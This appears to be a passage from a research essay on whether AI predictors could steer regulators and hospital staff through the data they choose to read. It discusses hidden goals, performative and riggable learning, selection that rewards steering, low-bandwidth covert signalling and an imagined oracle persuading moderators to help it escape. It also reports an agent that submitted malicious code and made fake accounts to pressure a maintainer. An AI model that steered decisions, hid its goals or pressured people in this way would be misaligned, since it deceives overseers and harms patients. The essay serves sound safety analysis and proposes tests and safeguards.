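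The objection is right about beliefs, but the regulator's decision depends on whether the belief crosses a threshold. Two studies can produce the same average belief but differ greatly in how often they push the belief across the threshold, as A and B do. If the regulator instead reduced the maximum dose in proportion to the probability of harm, the average reduction would be the same after either study. Brocas and Carrillo make the same point about a hiring committee, whose chair gains nothing by controlling the discussion if the chance of a vote for the candidate rises linearly with the quality that discussion reveals. But many important decisions, such as suspensions, convictions and appointments, don't have a proportional version.

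The objection also holds only if the regulator understands the study, because conservation of expected evidence protects only people who know how likely each result was. If the regulator believed that A flagged only 10 per cent of harmless drugs, a flag would raise the estimate to 81 per cent. A flag would still occur 60 per cent of the time, so the regulator's average estimate would rise from 30 to 49 per cent.

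### Asking for the most valuable answer

A similar argument arose in the comments on *Reward function learning* (2018), Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post about AI systems that learn their goals from people. A commenter proposed that such a system should ask the questions with the greatest value of information, which would help people sort out their preferences without being particularly manipulative. This proposal closely resembles the expected-information-gain rule for data requests.

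Armstrong replied that it could be "extremely manipulative". A series of questions might lead people to conclude that they wanted a lobotomy and permanent drugged pleasure, and if such a series existed, the system would have a reason to find it. The commenter answered that a question has little value if the system already knows the answer. A system that respects conservation of expected evidence can never expect a series of questions to change, on average, its estimate of what people want. The commenter added that asking is reasonable if the system is unsure whether people want something, and that if it is confident but wrong, the error was there before it asked anything.

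This answer works well for questions about a fixed fact, such as whether a drug injures the liver, though it has the gap that A and B exploit. It works less well for questions about preferences. Armstrong had pointed out earlier in the exchange that when an AI asks people what they want, it learns about them, they learn about themselves, and they form new preferences. He thought these effects were impossible to separate cleanly. The commenter proposed keeping the system from anticipating the manipulative effects of its questions. That would stop it from planning such effects, but the questions could still have them. Armstrong also worried that a system that treats a person's "yes" as permission would seek the answer even when it has nothing to learn from it.

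### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these ideas into definitions. They consider an agent that learns its reward function, the measure of success it should pursue, while it is acting. Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and will ask a parent which to be, accepting the answer of whichever parent it asks. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, worth 10 compared with 1 for medicine.

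A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does, and riggable otherwise. Whether the child's learning process has these properties depends on what the child knows about its parents.

| What the child believes | Type of learning |
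|---|---|
| The parents agree, with equal chances of "banker" and "doctor" | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the last row, the child picks its own career by picking a parent. In the middle row, its choice of parent can still determine the answer but can't shift it in either direction on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that an unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent if the set of possible environments is large enough.

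A chess example shows why unriggable learning isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal, so that it will want its own side to lose. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal.

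In a more mundane case from Armstrong's 2018 post, a robot can ask either an adult or an infant whether it should cook or wash. The infant answers at random but is one square closer, so the robot's best policy is to ask the infant. The learning is unriggable because both answers are equally likely from either person. A rule requiring the robot to always ask the infant would even be uninfluenceable. In a comment on Armstrong's later post *Learning and manipulating learning*, a critic described a possible reward function that measures how much the human smiles. An agent that cannot influence whether this becomes its goal can still have a reason to influence the human.

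The regulator's case shows another limit of the definitions by Armstrong and colleagues, which protect what the system learns but not the decision that depends on it. No search of old records can change whether the drug injures the liver, so a predictor that updates correctly on those records is learning in an uninfluenceable way. But its choice between A and B still moves the suspension rate from 60 per cent to 14 per cent, and a regulator needs protection from that influence too.

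But some questions a regulator might ask are riggable. Suppose the regulator asks whether the drug's risk is acceptable, and under the rules the first specialist consulted decides. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the liver specialist will say no and the heart specialist will say yes, it can determine the answer by choosing which one to consult. The regulator could avoid this by naming the specialist in advance.

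### What disclosure can do

The prosecutor already publishes every result, so requiring publication doesn't solve the problem. Registering the plan in advance helps more. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that major medical journals consider a randomized trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling anyone. If the predictor had to register how many files it would read, it couldn't stop when the probability reached 50 per cent, but it could still register study A and carry it out as planned.

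The regulator would also need to know which other studies were available. In theory, people who choose what to disclose end up revealing everything, because a sceptical audience assumes the worst about whatever they leave out. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved a result of this kind in 1986, and an early draft by Brocas and Carrillo applies it to evidence that the audience can verify. *The credibility crisis in research* points out that this reasoning fails if the audience doesn't know what could have been disclosed.

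With a short menu of studies with known error rates, the regulator could see that A raises many false alarms and ask for something better. But nobody can compare a set of 20 individual files chosen from 1,000 with all the alternatives, because there are more than 10⁴¹ possible sets.

Choosing files at random would take the choice away from the predictor, but small random samples can be misleading. If 10 per cent of patients have a liver injury, ten randomly chosen files will include no patient with the injury about 35 per cent of the time. *Adversarial Sampling* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in jury selection, citizens' assemblies and the choice of test cases from large groups of lawsuits. Random selection can produce an unrepresentative group, and the people who know enough to correct it have opposing interests in who is included.

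### What rivals can do

Opposing interests can be useful. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011) models several senders who choose what evidence to gather, where a rival can add evidence but not remove it.

Suppose study A has raised the probability of harm to 50 per cent, and a rival who wants the drug to stay on sale can order another study. The rival could choose one that proves harm for 2 per cent of harmful drugs and otherwise finds nothing. It would find nothing 99 per cent of the time, lowering the probability to 49.5 per cent, and the regulator would no longer suspend the drug. The original steerer would then want another study to raise the probability again. One of the two has a reason to add evidence as long as the regulator is uncertain, so if evidence is free and unlimited, the contest ends only when the regulator learns whether the drug is harmful.

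When evidence is expensive, they may stop well before that. According to a USC news release on Brocas and Carrillo's work, competition from diverse media and publicly funded research weakens influence through ignorance, and in some circumstances removes it. But *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* finds that when experts can hide what they learn, adding more of them can reduce each one's incentive to investigate. An expert who misses favourable evidence loses less when there are other experts, because their evidence will tend to correct the decision-maker's suspicion that the expert is hiding something.

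In a laboratory experiment by Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, decisions were also no better with two competing senders than with one. The two senders were equally informed, had conflicting interests and could misreport at a cost. That setting is less favourable to competition than the regulator's, where every result is true. Still, I would trust a rival more if it had to publish everything it found. It would also need a different goal, which a second copy of the same predictor might not have.

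### What the regulator's own studies can do

The regulator could also order studies without asking either side. Brocas and Carrillo consider a decision-maker who can pay to learn the truth after the leader stops. The leader therefore provides enough evidence that paying isn't worthwhile, so the decision-maker makes better decisions without ever having to pay.

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for the liver drug. Let k be the cost of a complete study, as a share of what the regulator gains by making the right decision instead of the wrong one. A regulator who suspends at probability q is right with probability q, while buying the study guarantees the right decision at a cost of k. The regulator therefore buys the study unless q is at least 1 − k. For any k below 0.5, a steerer must now push the probability all the way to 1 − k, and the highest possible suspension rate falls from 0.3/0.5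 to

0.3 / (1 − k).

If the study costs 40 per cent of the value of a right decision, the limit is 50 per cent. If it costs 10 per cent, the limit is 33 per cent, which is close to the true rate of harm. Wrongful suspensions fall even faster, from 30 in every 100 drugs under study A to about 3.

This looks like the strongest of the remedies, because the regulator doesn't have to detect steering, know which studies the predictor rejected, or find a rival with the opposite bias. But it works only if the study costs far less than a mistake would and finishes soon enough to inform the decision. If the complete study takes two years, the regulator must still decide what to do with the drug in the meantime, with only the evidence the predictor chose.

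## Whether training would lead a predictor to steer through its reads

The prosecutor wanted a conviction, and the steerer in the liver example wanted the drug suspended, but a predictor has no such aim unless its training produces one. Whether training would do so depends largely on timing, because a read can lower the predictor's loss by changing what people do only if they can react to it before the outcome that determines the loss.

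### When people react before the outcome

No read can change whether the drug injures the liver, but a regulator will also want forecasts of events that people can still prevent. Suppose the question is whether a hospital ward will record a case of liver failure next month, and the chance is 50 per cent. The predictor can open an old file about liver failure. The file contains nothing useful about the ward, but the staff see the read on their screen, suspect the drug and warn their patients. The chance of a case falls to 5 per cent. If the predictor has learned that such warnings follow such reads, it will honestly report 5 per cent, and its expected loss falls from 1 bit to

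−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.29 bits.

An informative read could do equally well. Suppose the predictor can read some laboratory results without anyone noticing, and these results correctly show 95 per cent of the time whether there will be a case. After reading them, the predictor reports a probability of either 5 or 95 per cent, and its expected loss is again 0.29 bits.

| What the predictor reads | Chance of a case | What it reports | Expected loss (bits) |
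|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Informative results, unseen by staff | 50% | 5% or 95% | 0.29 |
| A useless file that prompts a warning | 5% | 5% | 0.29 |
| A useless file that falsely reassures staff | 95% | 95% | 0.29 |

Training on the loss alone would reward the last three reads equally, because log loss rewards predictable outcomes, whether they are good or bad. The warning happens to protect patients, but the false reassurance scores just as well even though it makes nearly every month a bad one.

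We can find such incentives before training by drawing a causal influence diagram. It has nodes for the system's decision, its utility (here, the negative of the loss) and everything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. To check for one on the staff's warning, we keep the read and the file's contents as they are, but suppose the staff behave as they would have without the read. If this changes the expected utility under every optimal policy, the system has the incentive. The expected utility does change in the example, because the chance of a case goes back to 50 per cent.

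Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. The liver-failure forecast has one:

read → staff's screen → warning → liver failure → loss.

Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its posts influence users' opinions, and those opinions influence clicks, so the system may earn more reward by making users more emotional and their clicks easier to predict. If the designers instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts users would make with their original opinions, changing those opinions no longer affects the reward.

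The criterion is better at ruling out incentives than at measuring them. A path means an incentive is possible for some choice of numbers, but Everitt and colleagues note that the diagram can't show how strong it is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses similar path criteria for intention. If no path leads from a decision to an outcome, the system can't cause that outcome, intentionally or otherwise, but a path alone doesn't establish intent.

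The incentive could be tiny in practice. Suppose staff notice only 5 reads in 100, as in the earlier example of a rarely watched screen, and the predictor can't tell which ones. Opening the file then lowers the chance of a case from 50 to 47.75 per cent and reduces the predictor's expected loss by about 0.0015 bits. The laboratory records in the first example of a useful read reduced the loss by almost 200 times as much. If the predictor could also find out whether the staff had issued a warning, its expected loss would fall by about 0.04 bits, because it could report 5 per cent in the months when they had.

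A strong response from the staff also makes honest reading less valuable. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) models a forecaster who pays for information about an outcome that a policy-maker will try to control. If a central bank knew the state of the economy and could always bring inflation to 2 per cent, the forecaster could predict 2 per cent without studying the economy. If policy cancelled half of every disturbance, the part of the outcome's variance due to the economy would fall to a quarter of its original size, and the forecaster would have less reason to buy information. The forecaster in this model can't influence the policy-maker, but a predictor whose reads can prompt the intervention may gain more from prompting it than from learning about the patients.

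### Stable predictions and optimal ones

This is a form of performative prediction, the problem of predictions that change their own outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (2020) separates two things a developer might mean by the best model. Let θ be a model's settings, D(θ) the distribution of data after its deployment, and ℓ the loss. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with the data z drawn from D(θ).

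A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model, including whatever it gains by changing the data. A performatively stable model only has to be the best fit to the data that result from its own deployment. The two can differ considerably. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods for finding stable models arrive at the model with the highest performative risk.

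The theory is about predictions, but θ can also include the query rule. Never opening the liver-failure file is stable, because in the data from such a predictor, cases occur in half of all months and are unrelated to the file, so the data provide no reason to open it. However, always opening the file is optimal, because it reduces the loss to 0.29 bits.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes deployment as a repeated cycle in which developers optimise a model and the data then shift in response. This cycle can remove the visible read. If the predictor always opens the file, cases occur in 5 per cent of months in the new data whatever the file contains, so the file looks useless. If reading is penalised even slightly, retraining on these data will eliminate the read. Warnings then stop and cases return to 50 per cent, while the predictor still reports 5. Its loss jumps to 2.2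 bits until the next retraining corrects it. So ordinary retraining doesn't necessarily teach a predictor to steer. The danger comes from methods that try different query rules in the world and keep the ones with the lowest loss.

Checking the predictor's accuracy would not reveal that this had happened. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes. On the ward, a predictor that reports 5 per cent and sees cases in 5 per cent of months is perfectly calibrated, even though it caused that rate.

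### Which training methods find the shortcut

A system can have an incentive without learning to act on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this with very simple tests in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. They describe an incentive to cause such a shift as hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there.

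In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, with squared error as the loss. The best prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the current loss and removes the other number's variance from the next step's loss.

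Gradient descent, which adjusts the learner to reduce its current loss, almost never led to the trick. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often adopted the trick, even though the loss function had not changed. Learners that happened to make their own future easier had lower losses by the time the method compared them, so it copied them.

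A second test showed that selection between learners isn't always necessary. An agent chose between cooperating and defecting, where cooperating lost it half a point immediately and earned it a point on the next turn. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only the current turn's reward, so it should have defected. But when trained with Q-learning, a standard method, it still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so it tends to receive the extra point on turns when it cooperates. Q-learning credited that point to the current action, although the previous one had earned it.

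Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner but also changed users' interests more. The extra shift appeared only in learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that weak systems may pass a test that stronger ones would fail. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in both small tests but did not work well for the recommender. These were all toy environments built to make influence possible, and the learners acted through predictions or recommendations rather than lookups.

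For a predictor's reads, the problem may be worse than these tests suggest. Short-sighted training hid the incentive in the number-prediction test because the benefit came one step later, but on the ward it comes on the same question. A query rule chooses from a list of possible reads, and such choices are often trained with reinforcement learning, which tries a read and then makes it more or less likely in future depending on the final loss. If that loss depends on what happens on the ward next month, this method directly rewards opening the visible file, even with a single predictor and no weight given to later questions.

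### Training on outcomes that are already settled

The incentive to steer through reads disappears if every outcome used in training was settled before the predictor read anything. If developers train it on ward records from 2015 to 2025, for example, opening a file in 2026 can't warn a patient in time to change a recorded outcome. Reads can then reduce the predictor's loss only by informing its predictions, so training doesn't reward it for opening a file with no useful information.

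Scientist AI, the design from Bengio and LawZero, makes this a general rule. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a Brazilian World Cup player who is asked to predict the tournament. The player could predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. Consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for making its own predictions come true like this. Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training objective, the rule that updates the predictor, and the choice of which saved version to keep. The requirement covers an answer's predicted and desired effects as well as its real ones. The predictor may still learn to forecast those effects when someone asks about them.

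In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) gave two conditions for avoiding this. The AI and the world should have no two-way interaction during training, and training should not reward anticipated interaction. Otherwise, a predictor that models its own influence might bias its answers to reduce errors it expects to make later.

The formal definition works by swapping possible futures. Take any relabelling σ of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the predictor Q with its questions relabelled in the same way. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if

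J(Q) = J(σQ), for every such σ.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate consequence invariance with a number that moves up or down one step at a time. The chance of moving up equals the published prediction, kept between 25 and 75 per cent, so any prediction in that range is self-fulfilling. A predictor could steer the number towards 10 by publishing 75 per cent whenever it was below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above. This would push the number up at both 5 and −5. But up and down are interchangeable under the prior, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes up at −5 must push down equally hard at 5, and therefore can't steer the number towards 10 from every starting point. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer the number towards zero, which is equally far from 5 and −5, and that consequence invariance is difficult to check from a system's behaviour.

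They argue that an attempt to manipulate which data people collect in future is "unrewarded by the current training signal", because the current run uses a fixed dataset. The same reasoning applies to a read that prompts a warning. It seems correct, but it shows only that training doesn't reward steering. The predictor's reads can still alarm people by accident, and its behaviour may change once its reads have effects they never had in training.

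### What a query rule learns from old records

Rubi and Johannes explain in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* why the second possibility is hard to exclude. An oracle's predictions never affect the outcomes in historical data, so two systems can behave identically throughout training and differ after deployment. One might report its honest probabilities, and the other whatever it expects to score best. Under log loss, these reports are the same when the forecast can't affect the outcome. But suppose a forecast of either 30 or 80 per cent would make itself true. The score-seeking system would choose 80, because its expected loss would be 0.72 bits instead of 0.88, while the honest system would have no reason to favour either.

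Rubi and Johannes think training is more likely to produce the honest system because it is simpler. Both systems have to work out the probabilities, but the score-seeking one then has to calculate what to report, and that extra work gains nothing during training.

For reads, simplicity seems instead to favor steering. A natural query rule picks the read with the lowest predicted uncertainty afterward. On old records, this is the same as picking the most informative read. On a live ward, a predictor that has learned how staff react to the liver-failure file will predict much less uncertainty after opening it, so the rule will open it. To exclude this effect, the rule needs an extra step that holds the chance of a case constant while calculating what the file would reveal. The formula for expected information gain assumes that this chance stays constant, but training only on old records wouldn't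 reward a rule for learning the extra step.

This requires the predictor's model of the world to include the fact that people react to its reads, but it doesn't require a desire to influence anyone. The predictor could infer that fact from general knowledge about hospitals or learn it from records of its own deployment.

### When reactions enter the next dataset

A dataset is fixed only for one training run. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a deployed model changes its environment and developers then retrain it on data from the changed environment. Bengio and colleagues allow people's observations of the effects of a predictor's answers to enter the dataset of a later run as ordinary evidence.

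Suppose the new dataset covers 1,000 months on different wards. The old predictor opened the liver-failure file in 500 of those months, and 25 of them had a case. It left the file closed in the other 500, and 250 of them had a case. The new run can't change these numbers. But if developers train a query rule to pick the reads that went with a low final loss, the rule will learn to open the file, because the average loss was 0.29 bits with the file and 1 bit without it. The recorded losses already include the reward for steering, so a fixed dataset isn't enough to remove the incentive. Developers also need outcomes that the recorded reads could not have influenced.

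Whether such training would break the rules of Scientist AI depends on how strictly developers interpret them. Bengio and colleagues say that a learned component that selects tool calls should be judged by whether it improves the training objective, not by whether it achieves an effect in the world. Their objective measures how far the predictor is from the correct Bayesian posterior, and reading a useless file does not bring it closer. But nobody can calculate that posterior exactly for questions like these, and the obvious substitute, log loss on recorded outcomes, would give the file credit for the warning.

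The incentive to steer can also return through selection between versions. Suppose a company runs ten versions of a predictor and keeps the one that forecast best last year. Even if each version trained on a fixed dataset with no reward for steering, one that happens to open alarming files will have had an easier year to forecast, and the company will keep it. This is population-based training with people making the selection once a year. It would violate the design of Bengio and colleagues, who say that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future predictors, though most buyers of forecasts would consider it sensible.

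Their proof also assumes that nobody constructed the data to cause some effect when the predictor is deployed. They think this would be difficult to do deliberately and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they leave such attacks out of their analysis. The assumption is reasonable for a dataset that people assemble from existing sources. It is weaker once a predictor's own data requests determine which tests hospitals run, because the next dataset then depends on the current query rule. The result may be only an unbalanced sample, as with the two hospitals, if that rule has no aim of its own. But the regulator most needs the assumption to hold when the rule does have an aim, and in that case it fails.

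### Perfect answers and a hidden goal

Suppose training never rewards steering but the predictor ends up with a hidden goal anyway, such as keeping the drug on sale. The objective that Bengio and colleagues use has a single minimum, the Bayesian posterior. A predictor that reaches it must give the correct probability for every question in every context, so it cannot pursue the goal by distorting its answers.

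But the context includes whatever the predictor has read. Many choices of reads can have equal loss, and in the earlier example, choosing between two such studies changed the suspension rate from 60 to 14 per cent. A predictor with a hidden goal could choose the study that suited it and then report an accurate probability. In the comments on *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, SilentCal (2018) raised a similar concern about a different oracle design, writing that rewarding the oracle for a correct answer "puts no constraints on how it gets that answer".

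Bengio and colleagues do not assume that training reaches the minimum, and their main theorem is about the imperfect predictors along the way. It groups predictors into narrow bands with roughly equal loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. The theorem states that at every step of training,

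P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

For example, if no band contains more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is short, and the main argument is for why both quantities are small. C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that leads towards dangerous predictors. R_shell should be small because serious harm would require many wrong answers that all fit together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot and must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent (the theorem does not rely on this), the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

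This argument doesn't carry over easily to a learned query rule. In the theorem, a predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, after a guardrail has screened them, makes harm sufficiently more likely than releasing nothing. But the reads happen before an answer is released or withheld. Suppose a read alarms staff so much that they take patients off a drug they need, raising the chance of a death from 1 to 10 per cent. That chance is then 10 per cent whether the answer is released or withheld, so the guardrail detects no added risk and lets the answer through.

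The counting is also different for reads. Suppose a predictor chooses 100 times between two studies that lead to equal loss. A single learned tendency, such as choosing the study that raises more flags, can make all 100 choices favour the same side. If a separate coin toss settled each choice, the chance of that would be about 10⁻³⁰. There is no obvious reason for such tendencies to be rare, because training pushes against wrong answers, which raise the loss, but not against a tendency that only affects ties.

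Part of the rarity argument still holds, because a tendency to pick studies with more flags is a bias rather than a plan. To pursue a goal over many months, a query rule would have to select reads that serve the goal, adjust when staff react unexpectedly, and remain useful throughout. Few randomly chosen rules would do that, and consequence-invariant training would not search for them. The Predictor in Scientist AI also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder, although it could leave traces in an access log and find them again if allowed to read it.

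Bengio and colleagues allow tool use only if it reduces error on the current question, supplies only information, and doesn't train the predictor to steer through its calls. They leave the design of a system with tools to later work, and their guarantee excludes the safety of agentic scaffolds. Their conditions also don't settle how to choose between equally informative studies. So the theorem doesn't show that a learned query rule is safe, and it gives no reason to think that one would be dangerous.

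### Wikipedia's moderators and AlphaGo's opponents

David Spies thinks that worries of this kind attribute too much human cunning to machines. *AI Safety, Anthropomorphizing, and Action Spaces* describes an imagined superintelligent oracle that picks stocks and can request pages from Wikipedia. People told Spies that this would be dangerous because the oracle might, for example, send strange requests that moderators would notice, with messages in them that persuaded the moderators to help it escape.

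Spies asks why AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, never arranged its stones to spell out a death threat. A frightened opponent might resign, and the rules allow it. More computing power or a larger board would not lead AlphaGo to try this, because its model of the game includes stones and territory but not human fear. Spies expects that an oracle trained to use Wikipedia would likewise not model page requests as a way to affect a moderator.

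This argument was stronger for systems that learn from a narrow world. A system trained on human text learns about people, including what moderators do, what server logs record and how persuasion works. Much of this is on Wikipedia. Scientist AI would go further, because Bengio and colleagues require its Predictor to forecast the effects of releasing its own answers. A predictor that couldn't anticipate people's reactions would also be of little use to a regulator who wants to know what a warning would achieve.

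A system that learns by trial and error also does not need a model of people to steer them. SilentCal proposed making an oracle safe by having it believe that its actions affect nothing, but conceded that this would be impossible for any design that works by "try random stuff, repeat whatever gets results". AlphaGo improved by playing against copies of itself, which threats could not frighten. If its developers had trained it for long enough against nervous people who resigned when they saw certain patterns, it could have learned to make those patterns without representing what they meant.

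Spies's second argument holds up better. Even an oracle that understands people would have to acquire a motive to influence them, and that motive would have to have no effect during training and appear only after deployment. Spies thinks it would be strange for training to select such a motive, and that a system would need rewards from the start for affecting the real world. This argument is similar to Bengio and colleagues' reasoning about fixed datasets and has the same weakness. A rule that selects queries to minimize the remaining uncertainty could begin to influence people after deployment without any change of motive.

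### Evidence on steering by reads alone

The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos 5, working as an agent in a cybersecurity test, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. The model acted by writing, not by reading. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that in simulated replays the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated.

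The incident makes it hard to argue that current models don't represent people. But it is poor evidence about predictors, because the agent had a task to complete and could send messages, while a predictor that only reads has much weaker means of influencing people and may have no task beyond answering the question.

None of the experiments described so far tested steering by reads alone. The learners in Krueger and colleagues' tests acted through predictions, recommendations or moves in a game. The closest result comes from Gurung and colleagues, who rewarded an agent only for finding the right documents. After this training, its searches revealed more to an observer. But the agent gained nothing from what the observer learned, so this was a side effect and not steering.

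A laboratory could test the incentive fairly easily by simulating the ward and training two query rules, one on outcomes that follow the staff's reactions and the other on outcomes settled beforehand. Both rules could open the useless but visible file. If only the first learned to open it, and stopped when trained with the screen switched off, the warning would be the likely cause.

A hidden goal is harder to test for, because a rule that always picks study A may only be following alphabetical order. Changing the regulator's threshold can separate the two. At a threshold of 50 per cent, study A leads to the most suspensions. At 60 per cent, a flag from A no longer reaches the threshold, but a flag from B still does. The change doesn't affect the studies' results or their losses. A rule that follows the alphabet would therefore keep choosing A, while a rule aimed at getting the drug suspended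 would switch to B.

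## Designs that keep a predictor's reads from influencing people, and what they cost

Designers can remove much of the risk by writing the query rule themselves instead of training one. For example, a rule that picks studies in alphabetical order has no goal, and anyone can check what it will do next. Designers can also hide the reads, restrict the requests or change what training rewards. Each remedy leaves at least one of the three routes open, so a regulator would need to combine several.

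### A query rule written by hand

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of tool calls to the scaffold or to people. They require each call to reduce error on the current question, which rules out a read that alarms the staff but finds nothing useful. Results may enter the predictor only as information, so a new document is processed the same way as the training data. A letter demanding the drug's withdrawal, for example, becomes a record that a doctor wrote the letter. The calls also must not train the predictor to steer, so nobody may train it on how staff reacted to its reads.

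Handwritten code can meet the first of these requirements where a learned rule might not, because a programmer can make it hold the chance of liver failure constant while it calculates what a file would reveal. The useless file then has an information gain of zero, however the staff would react to it.

The code also has to settle ties. Studies A and B differ by only about 0.0002 bits in expected loss, yet the regulator suspends the drug 60 per cent of the time after A and 14 per cent after B. The scaffold could treat any studies within 0.01 bits of each other as tied and take the one with the lowest catalogue number. Let x be the question, D the data returned so far, and G any hidden goal the predictor might have. If the code works out the reads R from x and D alone, then

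H(R | x, D) = 0, and therefore I(G; R | x, D) = 0.

Two predictors with opposite goals would make exactly the same reads.

This holds only if the predictor's outputs don't affect the rule. If the code stops reading once the predictor is 95 per cent confident, a predictor with a hidden goal can influence when the reading stops by slightly misreporting its probability. It is safer to fix the number of files in advance and to calculate each study's information gain from error rates that people measured earlier. The drawback is that the code will read more than it needs to on easy questions and too little on hard ones.

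A fixed tie-break can still push decisions in one direction. If A has the lower catalogue number, the regulator will suspend 60 per cent of drugs, just as a steerer would have wanted. Fornasiere and colleagues discuss a similar choice between several predictions that would each come true if published. They suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, for example by picking the prediction that commits to least about the future. Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to prefer the safer option, as long as the criterion is explicit and someone audits it. For the regulator, an explicit criterion seems better than catalogue order, which also has consequences that nobody chose. The scaffold could break ties in favour of the study that leads to more correct decisions, which here is B, with 84 per cent correct against 70 for A.

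Outsiders may also learn to exploit a fixed order. If the scaffold always opens the first 20 files alphabetically, a drug company could name its most flattering reports so that they sort first. Choosing files at random prevents this and still keeps the predictor's goals from affecting the choice, provided the predictor can't influence the draw.

Developers who want to keep a learned rule can at least limit its options. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "low-bandwidth" oracle that must pick its answer from a list of safe ones. Developers could likewise make a predictor pick from 32 approved reading plans, so that each choice carries at most 5 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that messages that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. Two oracles with 5 bits each can together send any of 1,024 messages, and a predictor that picks a plan every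 week could send up to 260 bits in a year.

None of these measures hides a read from people or stops a blood test from being done. A handwritten rule removes the predictor's control over all three routes, but people still react to what the rule does.

### A fixed copy, read in full

Suppose the hospital copies its records on the first of every month, regardless of which questions are pending, and the predictor reads only the copy. The database's own log then records one bulk transfer a month and no searches for liver failure. This extends Lampson's remedy of giving a reader its own copy of a file. It also breaks the feedback loop through test orders, because liver tests that staff order out of suspicion can't reach the predictor while it's still working on the question.

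The predictor can still choose which files in the copy to read, and whoever runs the machine that holds the copy can see those choices. To remove the choice, the predictor has to read every file in a set order. The staff then learn what the regulator asked but nothing about what the predictor suspects, as in the last row of the earlier table on routine checks.

Reading in full also does more than a handwritten rule about the content that comes back, because the predictor reads every file in the set. People still choose which records go in the set, and they should do so before they know the question.

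The main drawback is the extra computation. A hospital with 50,000 discharge summaries of 500 words each has 25 million words to read, while a selection of 20 files has only 10,000. If the predictor can't hold that much text at once, it has to summarise the files in batches, which means it is again selecting what to keep. A standard form with the same fields for every patient would limit this. Monthly copies are also about two weeks out of date on average, which matters a great deal for a drug launched last month, though little for one that has been on sale for ten years.

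### Making no requests

A predictor that never asks for data can't influence people by asking. Fornasiere and colleagues take this approach with Scientist AI, partly because informative experiments can do harm. Scientist AI averages over rival theories and has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world", and they add that users would have no way to give it one.

How much accuracy a predictor loses by using only existing data depends on what those data can settle. Suppose that 2 per cent of patients on a drug have a liver injury, compared with 1 per cent of similar patients who don't take it. The drug may double the risk, or doctors may prescribe it to people whose livers are already in worse condition. If the records fit both explanations equally well, the predictor should give each a probability of 50 per cent, for an expected loss of 1 bit. More records of the same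 kind won't help, because they will fit both explanations too. A randomized trial that gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time would reduce the expected loss to 0.29 bits.

This is the part worth taking seriously in the common criticism that science needs experiments. *Who's working on it*, a LessWrong post about AI-controlled experiments, argues that models which rely on data collected by human scientists can find new connections, but shouldn't be called "AI scientists" until they work in a loop with physical experiments. GPT-5's protein experiments already used such a loop, and *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, suggests that these loops could greatly speed up discovery.

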